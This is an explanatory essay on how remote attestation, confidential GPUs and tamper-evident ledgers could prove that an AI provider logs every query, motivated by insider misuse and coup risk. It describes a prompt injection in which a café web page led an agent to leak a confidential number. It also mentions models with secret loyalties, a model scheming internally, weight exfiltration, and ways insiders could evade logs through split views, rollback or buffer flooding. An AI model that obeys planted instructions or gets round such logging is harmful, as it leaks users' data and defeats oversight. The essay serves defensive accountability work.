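# Remote attestation as proof to API clients that an AI provider logs their queries

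## What would it mean to prove to an API client that a provider logs its queries?

Remote attestation lets a distant party check what software a server is running, using evidence signed by a processor. A bank's computer might use it to refuse to connect to a machine in an unknown state. An AI provider, meaning a company that serves an AI model over an application programming interface (API), could in principle use it in a less common way, to show clients that its servers cannot answer a query without recording it.

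An API client cannot tell from a reply whether the provider logged the query. Suppose an insurer's claims program sends a provider a policyholder's letter, along with an account key and the name of a model, and asks for a two-sentence summary. A second or two later it receives the summary, a word count for billing and a request number. The insurer doesn't see what happens in between. A gateway checks the key, and a program on a GPU (the kind of processor that runs large models) produces the text. Another program may write the exchange to a log, but a script may delete the entry an hour later, or the provider may have a switch that turns logging off for chosen accounts. The insurer would receive the same reply in every case. The request number doesn't show that the query was logged, because software can issue numbers without recording anything. A provider's statement that it logs every query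 is therefore a promise that the insurer has no way to check, though it might sue if the promise turned out to be false.

### Why a promise might not be enough

People worry more about queries known only to a small circle than about whether the insurer's letter was logged. The people who run an AI company can also use its models, often better ones than clients get and with fewer restrictions.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the most serious version of this worry in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that once AI surpasses top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, a few executives or officials could keep those capabilities to themselves and use them to seize power, even in an established democracy. They also fear "secret loyalties", where a model trained to secretly serve one person passes that loyalty on to the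 systems it helps build. They consider senior insiders the most significant threat, and expect that a chief executive could demand unmonitored access, citing reasons such as productivity or legal liability.

Several of their remedies involve logging. They want AI companies to log internal use and review it for signs that someone tried to bypass security or plant a secret loyalty. Staff might be allowed to use models without guardrails only through APIs that log and monitor that use. Reviewers should look for patterns over many sessions, since a single request to find a software flaw looks much the same whether the person means to patch the flaw or exploit it. They acknowledge that review after the fact helps much only if the misuser needs many bad replies from the model, and in a military system one might be enough. They also point out that a court could subpoena the logs, which gives a company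 a reason not to keep them. This seems to deserve more than a footnote, because an offender inside the company would most want to prevent the records that would be most useful to a prosecutor.

The same applies to lesser abuses than a coup. An executive could plan a fraud with a model's help, or an official could use one to pick out political opponents for surveillance. Without a record of the queries, investigators would have to rely on testimony and whatever traces the plan left elsewhere.

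Insiders also tend to get the strongest models first. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) give the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was in use inside the company from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public heard of it. They add that Anthropic said in its risk report that month that its security standard did not cover sophisticated insiders. They propose that developers tell regulators, in confidence, how many staff can reach versions with reduced safety filters, how the company monitors access and whether it logs all interactions. A regulator who is told that the company logs all interactions would, like the insurer, have only the company's word for it.

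Others make the same demand for different reasons. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, list tamper-proof logging alongside access controls and insider-threat programmes as defences against secret loyalties. The essay *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* focuses more on the model itself scheming inside the company, and treats logging of all internal use as the minimum improvement. Convincing an outsider that such logs are complete is a separate problem from keeping them, and it requires some cryptography.

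### From a hash to an attested server

A cryptographic hash function turns any file, from a single word to a whole operating system, into a short string of fixed length called a hash. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. Someone who kept only a file's hash can therefore tell later whether the file has changed.

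A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a key. The signer produces the signature with a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the signature fits the message. If the message changes, the check fails. A signature shows who issued a statement, but the statement may still be false, so a provider can sign "we logged your query" without having logged it.

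The insurer lacks a signer that the provider does not control. Chip makers supply one in the trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that keeps code and data isolated from the machine's operator. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes an encryption engine that encrypts data before it goes into memory and decrypts it only for computation, so the protection holds even if an attacker has taken over the operating system. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP put a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine, inside a TEE. Some GPUs, such as NVIDIA's H100, can be included in the protected area.

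Isolation alone does not help a remote client. Bursell, the director of an industry consortium, illustrates this in his talk *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*. He asks Phil, whom he does not trust, to run a program inside a TEE. Phil says he has done so, but Bursell still has only Phil's word for it. The solution is to get the evidence from the chip, which hashes the software in the TEE and signs the hash with a key that traces back to Intel, AMD or NVIDIA. A checking service then examines both the signature and the hash.

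That hash is the measurement, and the whole exchange is remote attestation. Bursell loosely describes hashing every bit in memory. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) states more exactly that measurements cover the *initial* software and configuration. A measurement therefore identifies what the machine started with, and the client has to infer what it does later from how that software behaves.

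*RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the standard names for the parties. The *attester* produces the evidence, the *verifier* appraises it, and the *relying party* acts on the result. In the running example, the provider's server is the attester and the insurer's program is the relying party, which would hold back the letter if the check failed. The verifier could be software on the insurer's own machine or a service that someone else runs. The server might obtain a verdict in advance and show it to every client, or the client might receive the raw evidence and forward it to a verifier. Either way, the insurer has to trust the verifier, and if the provider controlled it, the insurer would again be relying on the provider's promise.

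A verifier also needs a reference value to compare the measurement with, which is the measurement the expected software would produce. If the provider simply announces this value, a match shows only that the server runs the software the provider intended. To establish that the software *logs* queries, someone outside the company must read the source code, check that no reply can leave before a log entry exists, and confirm that this code produces the published measurement. In Shiina and colleagues' system, users either review the code themselves or rely on an auditor they trust. If the provider later adds even one line to the measured code that exempts a single account from logging, the measurement changes and the insurer's program stops before it sends the letter.

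### A log that shows tampering

Software that always writes a log entry is of little use if someone can delete the entry the next day. A transparency log is an append-only record built so that readers can detect later deletion or alteration. It typically relies on a Merkle tree, which is a way of hashing many entries down to one short value. Here is a log with four entries, where H is the hash function and the insurer's query is entry 3:

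```
                 root = H(p, q)
                /              \
        p = H(a, b)          q = H(c, d)
        /        \            /        \
   a = H(1)   b = H(2)   c = H(3)   d = H(4)
```

To show the insurer that its query is in the log, the provider sends the signed root and two other hashes, *d* and *p*. The insurer hashes its own entry to get *c*, combines *c* with *d* to get *q*, and combines *p* with *q*. If the result equals the root, entry 3 is in the tree. The insurer doesn't need to see the other three entries. The proof stays short as the log grows because each doubling adds only one hash. A log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, and a log of a billion needs about 30. Cryptographers call the guarantee position binding. *QuarkShard* (2026), a blockchain paper that uses the same trees, states that no adversary can "open the same position to two different values"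 once the root is fixed.

If an employee alters entry 2, *b* changes, which changes *p* and then the root, so the root no longer matches the one the insurer kept. Adding four entries also changes the root, but the new root is the hash of the old root together with one hash that covers the new entries. That one extra hash is enough to show that the old entries are all still there.

A client would normally get this assurance as a receipt, a signed statement that a particular entry has been committed to a particular log. But an operator can still keep two trees and show different roots to different readers (a split view), or go back to an older root that predates an entry it wants to hide. Shiina and colleagues note that detecting this requires either parties other than the operator, such as readers who compare roots, or a log that itself runs in a TEE. The cryptography also doesn't force anyone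 to add an entry in the first place.

### Three claims about logging

A provider that advertises proof of logging could mean one of three quite different things.

The most modest claim is "my query was logged". The insurer can check this with a receipt and a few hashes, and hardly needs attestation, because if the entry is in a log whose root everyone shares, it does not much matter what software put it there. But the claim covers only one request, from a client who was not planning any misuse.

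The claim "Every query to this stack was logged" is much stronger. The serving stack is all the software between a client's request and the model's reply, from the gateway to the program on the GPU. Receipts cannot prove this claim, however many are collected, because a query that bypasses the log produces no receipt, and the insider who sent it will not report that one is missing. Attestation could fill this gap by letting a client infer from the software's identity that no request, its own or anyone else's, can get a reply without leaving a log entry. That inference is only as good as the code review behind it, and it covers only the machines that someone has checked.

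The claim "every use of this model was logged" is stronger still, because it covers computers that the client never contacts, including the ones on which staff try out models before release. A model's weights, the numbers that define it, are stored in files that can be copied. If an employee runs a second copy on a machine with no log, the attestation of the first machine remains valid. Attestation can show what one machine is running, but it cannot, by itself, show that no other machine is running the same model.

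Addressing the fear of a coup requires showing that the provider logs every query to the model, since a chief executive with bad intentions could bypass the public API. A client's receipt is the easiest evidence to provide, but it supports only the claim that the provider logged that client's own query, and clients are the people least under suspicion.

### Proof of keeping, with tools for hiding

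Proving to clients that a provider logs their queries is an odd goal, because attestation in AI services mostly serves to assure clients that the provider cannot see their prompts and so cannot keep a readable copy of them. Shiina and colleagues describe confidential AI in these terms, naming a Microsoft Azure service and similar efforts at OpenAI and Anthropic. Some providers also offer zero data retention, a promise not to keep prompts and replies after processing a request. A client who has asked for zero data retention would be surprised to receive proof that its prompts are stored.

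Technically, a measurement identifies software that records every prompt just as well as software that records none, and the code shows which it is. The same machine can both protect user data and keep records. The system that Shiina and colleagues built keeps user data confined by default, and before disclosing any, it must commit a record of exactly what will leave, to whom and why. A serving stack could go further and log every query in encrypted form, with an auditor or a court holding the key, so that the provider's staff could not read the log.

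The client's motive for wanting proof of confidentiality is harder to apply to logging. An insurer that demands proof that its prompts stay hidden is protecting itself and its policyholders, but proof that the provider has recorded those prompts mostly protects other people. The logging also creates another copy of the policyholders' letters for the insurer to worry about.

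## How does remote attestation work on a server with NVIDIA GPUs?

A server with NVIDIA's H100, the first GPU with a confidential-computing mode, produces two signed reports for remote attestation. The GPU signs a report about its own firmware, the low-level software that runs on the card. The Intel or AMD processor (the CPU) signs a report about the confidential virtual machine (VM) that holds the provider's software. Only the CPU's report can support a claim about logging, but a large model could not run at a useful speed inside the protected area without the GPU's confidential-computing mode.

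### From a fused key to a signed GPU report

NVIDIA has published only an outline of how this mode works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) filled in much of the rest for the H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They added probes to NVIDIA's open-source driver code, intercepted calls from the closed parts and compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents. They could not observe the inside of the chip directly, so parts of their account are inference.

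According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), NVIDIA burns a unique private key into the fuses of each H100 at the factory, keeps the matching public key and destroys every other copy of the private key. NVIDIA also issues a certificate, a signed statement that this public key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA GPU. The fused key and the chip's unchangeable start-up code are the root of trust, which a checker has to accept without further evidence.

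An administrator of the host machine switches the mode on by changing a setting on the card and resetting it. During the reset, the GPU blocks access to its memory, wipes it and sets up a firewall against the host. Several small processors on the chip then start in sequence, each running only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. An old version with a known flaw would pass the signature check, since NVIDIA signed that too, so the GPU also hashes what it loads, a practice called measured boot. It combines some of those hashes with its fused secret to create a second key, the attestation key, and uses the fused key to sign a certificate for the attestation key.

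With the mode off, a host administrator can read and change the GPU's control registers and memory. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the whole 16-megabyte register space in about 4.2 million reads of four bytes each. With the mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero. Another 1,042 locations still returned values, and the researchers ask NVIDIA to explain what those locations are for.

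The GPU's driver, the program that sends it work, runs inside the confidential VM. When the driver loads, it opens a session with the GPU under the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard that lets the parts of a computer authenticate one another. The driver and the GPU run a Diffie–Hellman exchange, in which each sends the other a public value and combines the one it receives with its own secret. Both arrive at a shared secret, which an eavesdropper who saw both public values cannot compute. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys that the two sides derive from it, 32 of them for the engines that copy data in and out of the GPU.

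The GPU cannot read the VM's protected memory, so every transfer goes through a bounce buffer in ordinary memory. The driver encrypts the data with AES-GCM, a standard cipher, before putting it there, so the host sees only ciphertext. The GPU copies the data in, decrypts it and processes it unencrypted. AES-GCM also attaches a short tag computed from the key and the message, and the GPU rejects data whose tag does not match. The driver and the GPU each keep a counter that changes how each message is encrypted. An attacker who records a message and sends it again will fail, because the receiver's counter has moved on (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). Gu and colleagues found that the contents of GPU commands are encrypted, but some bookkeeping data around them is still sent unencrypted.

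Results come back by the same route. Only the VM holds the matching keys, so text that the model generates on that GPU can be read outside it only after the VM decrypts it. This makes the VM a natural place for a logger.

When a checker requests a report, the GPU signs it with the attestation key. The report holds 64 records with hashes of firmware and settings, along with the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the card's start-up firmware. Intel (2026) shows a checked result for two newer GPUs. The result lists the chip model and software versions, and shows that debugging is off and that the measurements matched. It has no field for the AI model's weights or the program that serves them.

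### Why the CPU's report matters for logging

The gateway that accepts the insurer's request, the program that passes the text to the GPU and any logger between them all run on the CPU. If the provider deleted only the logger from the VM, the H100 would still report the same measurements. As Gu and colleagues describe it, software in the VM checks the GPU and then switches it to a ready state. The GPU doesn't check the VM's software before it accepts work, so a genuine GPU will also process queries from a VM that logs nothing.

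NVIDIA's design depends on the CPU. According to *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), the H100's confidential computing mode works only on a host whose CPU has a TEE and whose hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, supports it. The VM can also fully configure the GPU, so anyone who takes over the VM controls the GPU too. Intel therefore describes attestation of the GPU alone as incomplete.

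CPU reports vary in how much of the software they cover. Intel's TDX hashes the VM's initial contents, normally its virtual firmware, into a value called MRTD. Each later stage can add hashes of what it loads, such as the operating system and the serving program, to separate runtime registers. AMD's SEV-SNP signs a measurement of the VM's contents at launch. This measurement covers code loaded later only if those contents include that code's hash. To verify the logger, a client has to check a value that would change if the logger changed.

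*OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open-source system of the same name for running a language model confidentially on TDX and an H100. Its security analysis says that the measurements cover the firmware, the operating system's kernel and the application code. But where the paper lists what the client's program compares, the only CPU measurement it names is MRTD, the hash of the firmware. Many VMs share that standard firmware, so a client that compared nothing else could accept a VM from which someone had removed the logger.

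In OpenPcc's design, the gateway only passes ciphertext between the client and the GPU machine, so it doesn't need a TEE to keep prompts private, and it ran without one in the paper's tests. A logger in such a gateway could record that a request arrived but not its contents. A client that had verified only the GPU machine's attestation would also have no evidence about a logger running anywhere else.

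### Who checks the two reports

Composite attestation checks the CPU's and GPU's evidence in one procedure. In Intel's version, software on the server collects a signed TDX report, called a quote, and the GPU's report, and sends both to a checking service, Intel Trust Authority. Intel checks the quote itself and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service. NVIDIA compares the measurements with the reference values it publishes for each driver and firmware release, and returns a signed result. Intel includes that result in its own signed token, which it sends back to the server. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no token. Intel can also check GPU evidence with a local program, but that program still gets reference values and certificate revocation information from NVIDIA.

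NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a different arrangement, in which NVIDIA's own service checks the GPU's report together with the CPU's measurements, from either AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX. The two arrangements may be separate products. NVIDIA's service is the relevant one for a server with AMD processors, because Intel describes combined CPU and GPU checks only for TDX.

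The provider can also check the GPU with a program inside its own VM, but then the CPU's measurement has to cover that program too. Or the client can collect the raw evidence and verify all of it itself, though it still relies on the chip makers' keys and reference values.

The insurer or its auditor has to supply the reference value for the serving stack, no matter who does the checking. NVIDIA knows only the expected hashes of its own firmware, and Intel can issue a valid token for a VM running any software.

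### One check, from nonce to query

Suppose the insurer's claims program is about to send a policyholder's letter to a provider whose servers work roughly as OpenPcc's do.

The insurer first needs recent evidence. Otherwise the provider could keep showing clients a report from a day when the server ran the audited software. To prevent this, the server has to include a nonce, a random number used once, in the evidence before the chip signs it. Nertney specifies at least 128 random bits, and says that NVIDIA's service stores each nonce for 24 hours and rejects its reuse for the same GPU. In OpenPcc the nonce comes from Intel rather than from the client, and the gateway can give the same token to many clients until it expires after about five minutes. The insurer would therefore know that the evidence is at most a few minutes old. It can also ask the gateway for a new attestation.

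The verifier next checks the certificate chains. The GPU's chain has five certificates, leading from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root certificate. As Gu and colleagues describe it, the verifier uses its own stored copy of the root, because a compromised driver could supply a false one, and asks NVIDIA's online service whether any of the certificates has been revoked. The TDX quote has a similar chain that ends at Intel. With a composite token, Intel and NVIDIA have already checked these chains, and the insurer's program checks only Intel's signature on the token. OpenPcc's client downloads Intel's public keys from an address written in the token. A careful program would confirm that the address belongs to Intel, since a forger could substitute another.

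The program then checks that debugging is off on both the VM and the GPU, because a debug mode can expose the protected area. It also reads a status that shows whether the CPU's platform has Intel's latest security fixes. OpenPcc's client accepts a machine that Intel rates as out of date. That keeps the service running while operators install patches, but an insurer worried about a determined insider might prefer to refuse such machines.

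The program then compares the measurements with their reference values. For the GPU, it can read NVIDIA's verdict in the token, and for the VM, it compares the CPU's measurements with the audited values. This is the only step where the presence of a logger could affect the outcome.

A match still leaves open whether the insurer is talking to the machine that produced the report. A provider could attest a server that logs and take the letter on another that does not. OpenPcc closes this gap with a key pair that the VM generates when it starts. The private key never leaves the VM. When the VM asks for a quote, it submits the public key, and the hash of the nonce and that key goes into a field of the quote that the CPU signs. The insurer's program computes the same hash from the nonce and the public key it received:

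```
SHA-512(nonce, server's public key) = value in the signed token
```

If the two values agree, whoever holds the private key is inside the attested VM. (Attackers have found ways around parts of this chain, which a later section takes up.)

The insurer's program sends the letter only after this check succeeds. The program combines its private key with the server's public key to get a shared secret, derives an encryption key from that secret and encrypts the letter with AES-GCM. The gateway forwards the ciphertext, and the VM decrypts it, runs the model and encrypts the summary under the same key. The insurer can reuse the session until the token expires, so a busy claims program would repeat the full check every few minutes rather than for every letter.

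### From one GPU to a whole rack

OpenPcc ran a model with 8 billion parameters on a single H100 GPU, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. Frontier models need many GPUs, and the links between those GPUs also need protection. NVIDIA has extended its protection of these links with each GPU generation.

| Hardware | GPUs in the protected area | Traffic between those GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200), single-GPU mode | 1 | None |
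| Hopper, eight-GPU mode | 8 | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Up to 8 | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 in one rack | Encrypted |

On Hopper, the eight-GPU mode is called Protected PCIe. It assigns all eight GPUs in a server to one confidential VM and encrypts data passing between the CPU and the GPUs, but not data sent over NVLink, the fast connection between the GPUs. In 2023 NVIDIA had described encrypted NVLink transfers for the H100, but it dropped the encryption from this mode to improve performance and instead extended attestation to the switches that connect the GPUs. Gu and colleagues warn that someone able to intercept the NVLink connections might read or alter the data on them.

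Blackwell has dedicated circuits for encrypting NVLink, but software support came later. In August 2025 NVIDIA still listed the B200 for single-GPU use only. A user later confirmed in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* that eight-GPU B200 systems were working with a newer driver. Eight B200s have nearly 1.5 terabytes of usable memory in total, which is enough for a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each, with several hundred gigabytes left for working data.

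Splitting a large model or a service between servers complicates both attestation and the transfer of data between GPUs. Intel's service accepts evidence for at most eight GPUs in one request, so a model spread over four servers would come with at least four reports. The client, or an attested machine acting for it, would have to check every one. The confidential mode also blocks the usual direct path between GPUs in different machines, so data has to go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to the other CPU and then to the other GPU. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, say this makes it harder to process prompts and generate replies on separate machines, but they did not measure the effect.

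NVIDIA's newest platform, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends that boundary to a whole rack, with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA says the NVL72 is in full production, and its *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Rubin among the platforms that support confidential computing. VentureBeat reports that the NVL72 is the first rack-scale platform to encrypt every connection among those chips. A rack of that size could hold most models whole, so clients would not have to combine reports from separate servers.

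An outsider can check less when a provider uses its own custom chips. Google's Private AI Compute runs on AMD SEV-SNP and Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. According to OpenPcc, the TPUs' attestation is proprietary and relies on Google's own certificate authority, and Google has published neither the source code nor the compiled programs. An insurer buying from Google would be relying partly on a signature from the company it wanted to check. The paper's text treats Google as both the operator and the root of trust, but its comparison table lists the two as separate. The AMD processor might explain the difference, because AMD's signature would still cover a logger that ran in the VM. If another AI company rented TPUs, Google would be an outside signer, provided it let that company's clients see the evidence.

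### What the protection costs

The overhead has two parts, which published figures often combine. Confidential mode slows the hardware whenever it is on, while attestation takes time only when someone requests it.

OpenPcc gives the clearest recent figures for attestation. The test used one server with an Intel Xeon processor and one H100, running Llama-3 8B in a TDX VM, with the gateway and the client in two other VMs on the same machine. Collecting both reports and getting a composite token from Intel took 2.03 seconds, or 3.3 seconds from a cold start. The client's own checks took 1.53 milliseconds. Since many requests can share a token, the average cost per request is

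```
2,032 ms / (requests per token) + 1.53 ms
```

which comes to about 22 milliseconds for 100 requests and 3.6 milliseconds for 1,000. A single stream of replies, each 128 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), would get through about 200 requests in the five minutes that a token from Intel lasts. Each would then carry about 11 milliseconds of attestation.

The paper also compared the whole system with an unprotected service that had the same gateway, across 16 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests. The median delay before the first token grew by 6.73%, and the median loss in generation speed was 3.78%. The worst case was a 28.9% longer wait for the first token, for a single very short prompt. These figures include the slowdown from the hardware as well as from the extra encryption and checks, because the unprotected service ran with both TDX and the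 H100's confidential mode off. The paper, however, presents them as its system's own overhead, separate from the hardware's.

Asad and Grunseid, who work at the vendor Confidential.ai, isolated the effect of the hardware mode by switching it on and off on a server with eight B200s and changing nothing else. With well-tuned software, turning the mode on reduced a large model's throughput by about 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. Standard serving software without the tuning lost 30 to 40%, largely because it waited for each token to come back through the encrypted channel before giving the GPU more work.

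Most of the rest comes from two sources, according to their measurements. Each instruction from the CPU to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer with the mode on. In a synthetic test with 181 instructions per step, this made a step take 2.4 times as long, but the slowdown fell to 4% when the software bundled the instructions into one. Encrypting NVLink also reduced the bandwidth between GPUs by 10 to 18%. This has the most effect on long prompts with short answers, and the loss on eight GPUs reached 14% when replies were only 256 tokens long. Loading a model also takes longer, because the mode slows transfers to the GPU. In one test, they ran at 3.5 gigabytes a second with the mode on and 51.6 with it off. The slower speed is close to the 4 gigabytes a second that NVIDIA gave for the H100 in 2023.

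NVIDIA measured throughput losses of 1% to 7.5% on the newer B300, depending on the load. The upper end of that range is worse than the 98% of normal performance given in the article's subtitle. Both sets of figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the results, but both put the loss for a well-run service at a few percent. A provider might notice that on its electricity and hardware bills, but it would be a weak reason to refuse clients an attested service.

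NVIDIA also says that attestation adds no overhead to individual requests, because it typically happens once, when the machine starts. That is true for an operator who wants to confirm a machine's state before giving it the key to a model. Clients who want their own evidence need a current token, which adds the modest overhead that OpenPcc measured. None of these benchmarks includes a log, and a serving stack that committed a log entry before sending each reply would delay every request.

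## How could a serving stack prove that it logs every request it answers?

The insurer would need evidence of one property: no reply leaves the serving stack until a log that the client can identify contains an entry binding the caller, the request, the reply and the time. For a reply *r* to a request *q* from a caller *c* at time *t*, events have to happen in this order:

```
1. the log commits the entry (c, q, r, t)
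2. the stack sends r
```

An entry is committed only once it is part of the log's append-only history, not while it is waiting in a queue. The rule applies to every caller, so a reply to a chief executive's test account needs an entry just as the insurer's summary does.

Cheval, Moreira and Ryan (2023) proved a similar property for decryption in *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)*. They analysed a scheme in which several trustees each hold part of a decryption key and use it only after checking that the request to decrypt is in a transparency log. With an automatic proof tool, they showed that if anyone else learns an honest person's secret, that person will find the request in the log, provided that the person can reach the log and its proofs check out. Someone who cannot reach the log should assume that the decryption took place. A client of an AI provider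 would be in the same position, because cryptography cannot force the provider to show the log.

### Why a logging function is not enough

Finding a logging function in the measured code does not prove that the stack logs every request it answers. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, can log every request to its own API. But according to Kubernetes' *Auditing*, when it sends these records to a remote service, it normally buffers them and answers requests without waiting. If records arrive faster than it can send them, it drops the excess. An insider could flood such a logger with harmless requests and slip in a few others while the buffer was full. Only the strictest of the three modes rejects a request when the software fails to log its arrival. A separate policy file can also exempt chosen users, and if the operator supplies no file, Kubernetes logs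 nothing. The measurement would be the same in all these cases unless it covered those settings.

HashiCorp's Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys, comes closer. According to HashiCorp's *Audit devices*, Vault does not answer a request if none of its enabled loggers can record it. But on a new Vault server, logging is off until an administrator turns it on, and 16 API paths always bypass the log. Those paths handle tasks such as start-up and health checks and may be harmless, but an auditor would have to confirm that for each one.

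Signing the log doesn't fix these gaps. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, the operator logged every action. In the other, one more action broke the rules, and the operator left it out. The signed log is identical in both, so no check that reads only that log can tell them apart. Zhao also cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in a log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log caught none, while a log kept outside the software caught all 28.

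A claim of complete logging therefore needs a record that the audited party does not write. An attested logger can supply one even on the provider's premises, because staff cannot change the logger unnoticed. Every request must also pass through the logger. The confidential VM is the natural place for it, but the VM contains a lot of software, and an auditor has to rule out every other way for text to leave the VM, such as a debugging tool, a crash report or a file on an unencrypted disk.

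### Commit before disclosure

CORDE, the system that Shiina and colleagues built, enforces this kind of ordering for different events. It records user data that leaves the protected machine for the provider or a third party. It does not treat an encrypted reply to the user who requested it as a disclosure, so it does not log the reply. If the insurer's provider ran CORDE as it stands, the log would normally have no entry for the policyholder's letter or the summary.

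In one demonstration, a user gave an AI agent a confidential reference number, told it not to share the number, and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained an instruction to request another web address with the number in it, and the agent did so. Its answer to the user gave only the opening hours, but the log recorded the full address, including the number.

A provider could log every query by treating each reply as a disclosure too. This adapts Shiina and colleagues' design to another purpose, which they neither propose nor test.

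CORDE has an inference service, which runs the model, and a ledger service, which keeps the log. Each runs in its own TEE. The inference service sends the ledger an entry and releases data only after the ledger confirms the commit. When Shiina and colleagues made commits fail on purpose, the inference service did not release the data.

The programming language helps to enforce this order. CORDE's agent software is written in Rust, whose compiler applies strict rules about how programs use data. CORDE wraps everything derived from a user's data in a type that ordinary code cannot open. Functions that send data out accept only a second type, and a program can get a value of that type only through a library call that waits for the ledger's confirmation. The value cannot be copied, and sending it uses it up, so each entry covers at most one transmission. The function sends the recorded contents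 themselves, so the program can't log one text and send another. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) identifies that kind of swap as a way for an attacker to smuggle out a model's weights while the log shows ordinary replies.

A checking program then looks for other exits, such as code that writes private data to a file or a network connection. The agent code has only 184 lines, but following its calls into libraries led to 41,622 basic operations, which took under eight minutes to check. The checker does not look inside vLLM, the program that serves the model, or inside the code that identifies users, both of which Shiina and colleagues trust. This is a large exception for a log of all queries, since vLLM produces every reply. An auditor would have to review vLLM or confine it in some other way.

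The ledger itself can reply before an entry is permanent. CORDE's ledger runs on the Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), open-source software from Microsoft that also underlies its Azure Confidential Ledger service. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023) explains that several CCF nodes keep copies of the ledger, and one of them leads. The leader replies as soon as it has executed a request, but the entry is committed only once a signed Merkle root covering it has reached a majority of the nodes. If the leader fails in between, its successor may discard the entry. A serving stack that treated CCF's first reply as confirmation could therefore send a client an answer whose log entry later vanished, even if nobody cheated. CORDE avoids this by waiting for the commit.

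### Which log, and is all of it there?

Shiina and colleagues point out that putting the log in a TEE does not by itself rule out a split view. A provider could run two genuine ledgers that both pass attestation, have its serving stack write to one, and show clients the other.

CORDE's solution is to identify each log by a public key. The ledger generates the key pair inside its TEE when it starts. Each inference machine is set at start-up to use one ledger, and it reports that ledger's measurement and public key on request. Before sending data, the client checks by attestation that the inference machine runs the expected software and is set to use the expected ledger. When the client later reads its records, it checks their signatures against the same public key. A second ledger would have a different key, so its records would fail this check.

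This works as long as everyone knows the right public key. In CORDE, the provider publishes it, and Shiina and colleagues leave open how users can trust the publication. They also suggest giving each customer a separate ledger to increase capacity. That is reasonable when each user only wants to see disclosures of their own data, but for a log of all queries, separate ledgers would bring back the split view. The insurer and an auditor could each have a different complete log, while staff used machines that write to a third log unknown to both.

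The provider would need to publish one list of all its logs, and readers would need to confirm that they all see the same list. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses similar comparisons for chat histories. The user and the server both sign a Merkle root that covers the whole account, and the user's devices exchange roots over encrypted channels. If the server has shown two devices conflicting histories, its signatures are evidence that it did so. Clients and auditors could compare lists of logs in the same way, but these comparisons would still miss a copy of the model on a machine that writes to no log.

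Once the insurer knows which log to read, it must check that no entries are missing. Suppose it has sent 4,212 letters through a stack that adapts CORDE. The ledger numbers each caller's entries from 1 upwards. To read its entries, the insurer sends a nonce, and the ledger returns a signed statement containing the nonce, the insurer's identity and the number of its latest entry, 4,212. Each entry comes with signed evidence of its contents, owner and number. The insurer's program then checks that it has every entry from 1 to 4,212.

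If an employee deleted entry 3,980, the numbering would have a gap, and if they altered it, its signature would no longer verify. The employee might instead replay a signed statement from last week, when the latest number was 4,100, but it would contain the wrong nonce. A third party with the ledger's public key could repeat all these checks.

The employee could also attempt a rollback by restarting the ledger from an old copy of its disk. CORDE's ledger keeps its latest state in protected memory and compares the disk with it, so old data produces an error. A CCF node that crashes has to rejoin the others under a new identity instead of resuming from its own disk. With three nodes, the ledger survives the loss of one. If it loses two permanently, CORDE does not rebuild it from disk. A new ledger starts with a new key, and anyone who asks for the old log gets an error.

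*The Forking Way* (2024) describes another CCF safeguard, against attackers who run an old copy of a ledger or clone it. CCF's view number rises when the nodes elect a new leader, so a client can compare the ledger's current number with the last one it saw. If the current number is lower, the ledger has been rolled back, and the client withholds its data. These protections all rely on the TEEs. *Pirateship* (Mishra, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) notes that ledgers of this type are generally designed to handle node crashes, on the assumption that every node can otherwise be trusted, so the design does not account for an attacker who breaks into one node's TEE.

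The insurer can get some evidence without waiting for a later read. Because the commit comes before the reply, the stack could attach a receipt to each reply, and the insurer's program could reject any summary that came without one. The insurer can check a CCF receipt offline and keep it in case the ledger disappears. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes signed statements that bind an API request to its reply, but notes that such a statement does not show that the reply is true, that the provider added no hidden prompt, or that the model is the one the client expected.

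### What CORDE assumes about the provider

The most important assumption Shiina and colleagues make in CORDE is that the provider wants to keep its users' trust, and so avoids any cheating that users could detect, but will look at private data if it can do so unnoticed. That seems a fair description of a company tempted to read its customers' prompts. It fits a chief executive planning a coup less well, because someone who expects to control the country within a month may not care what an auditor finds afterwards.

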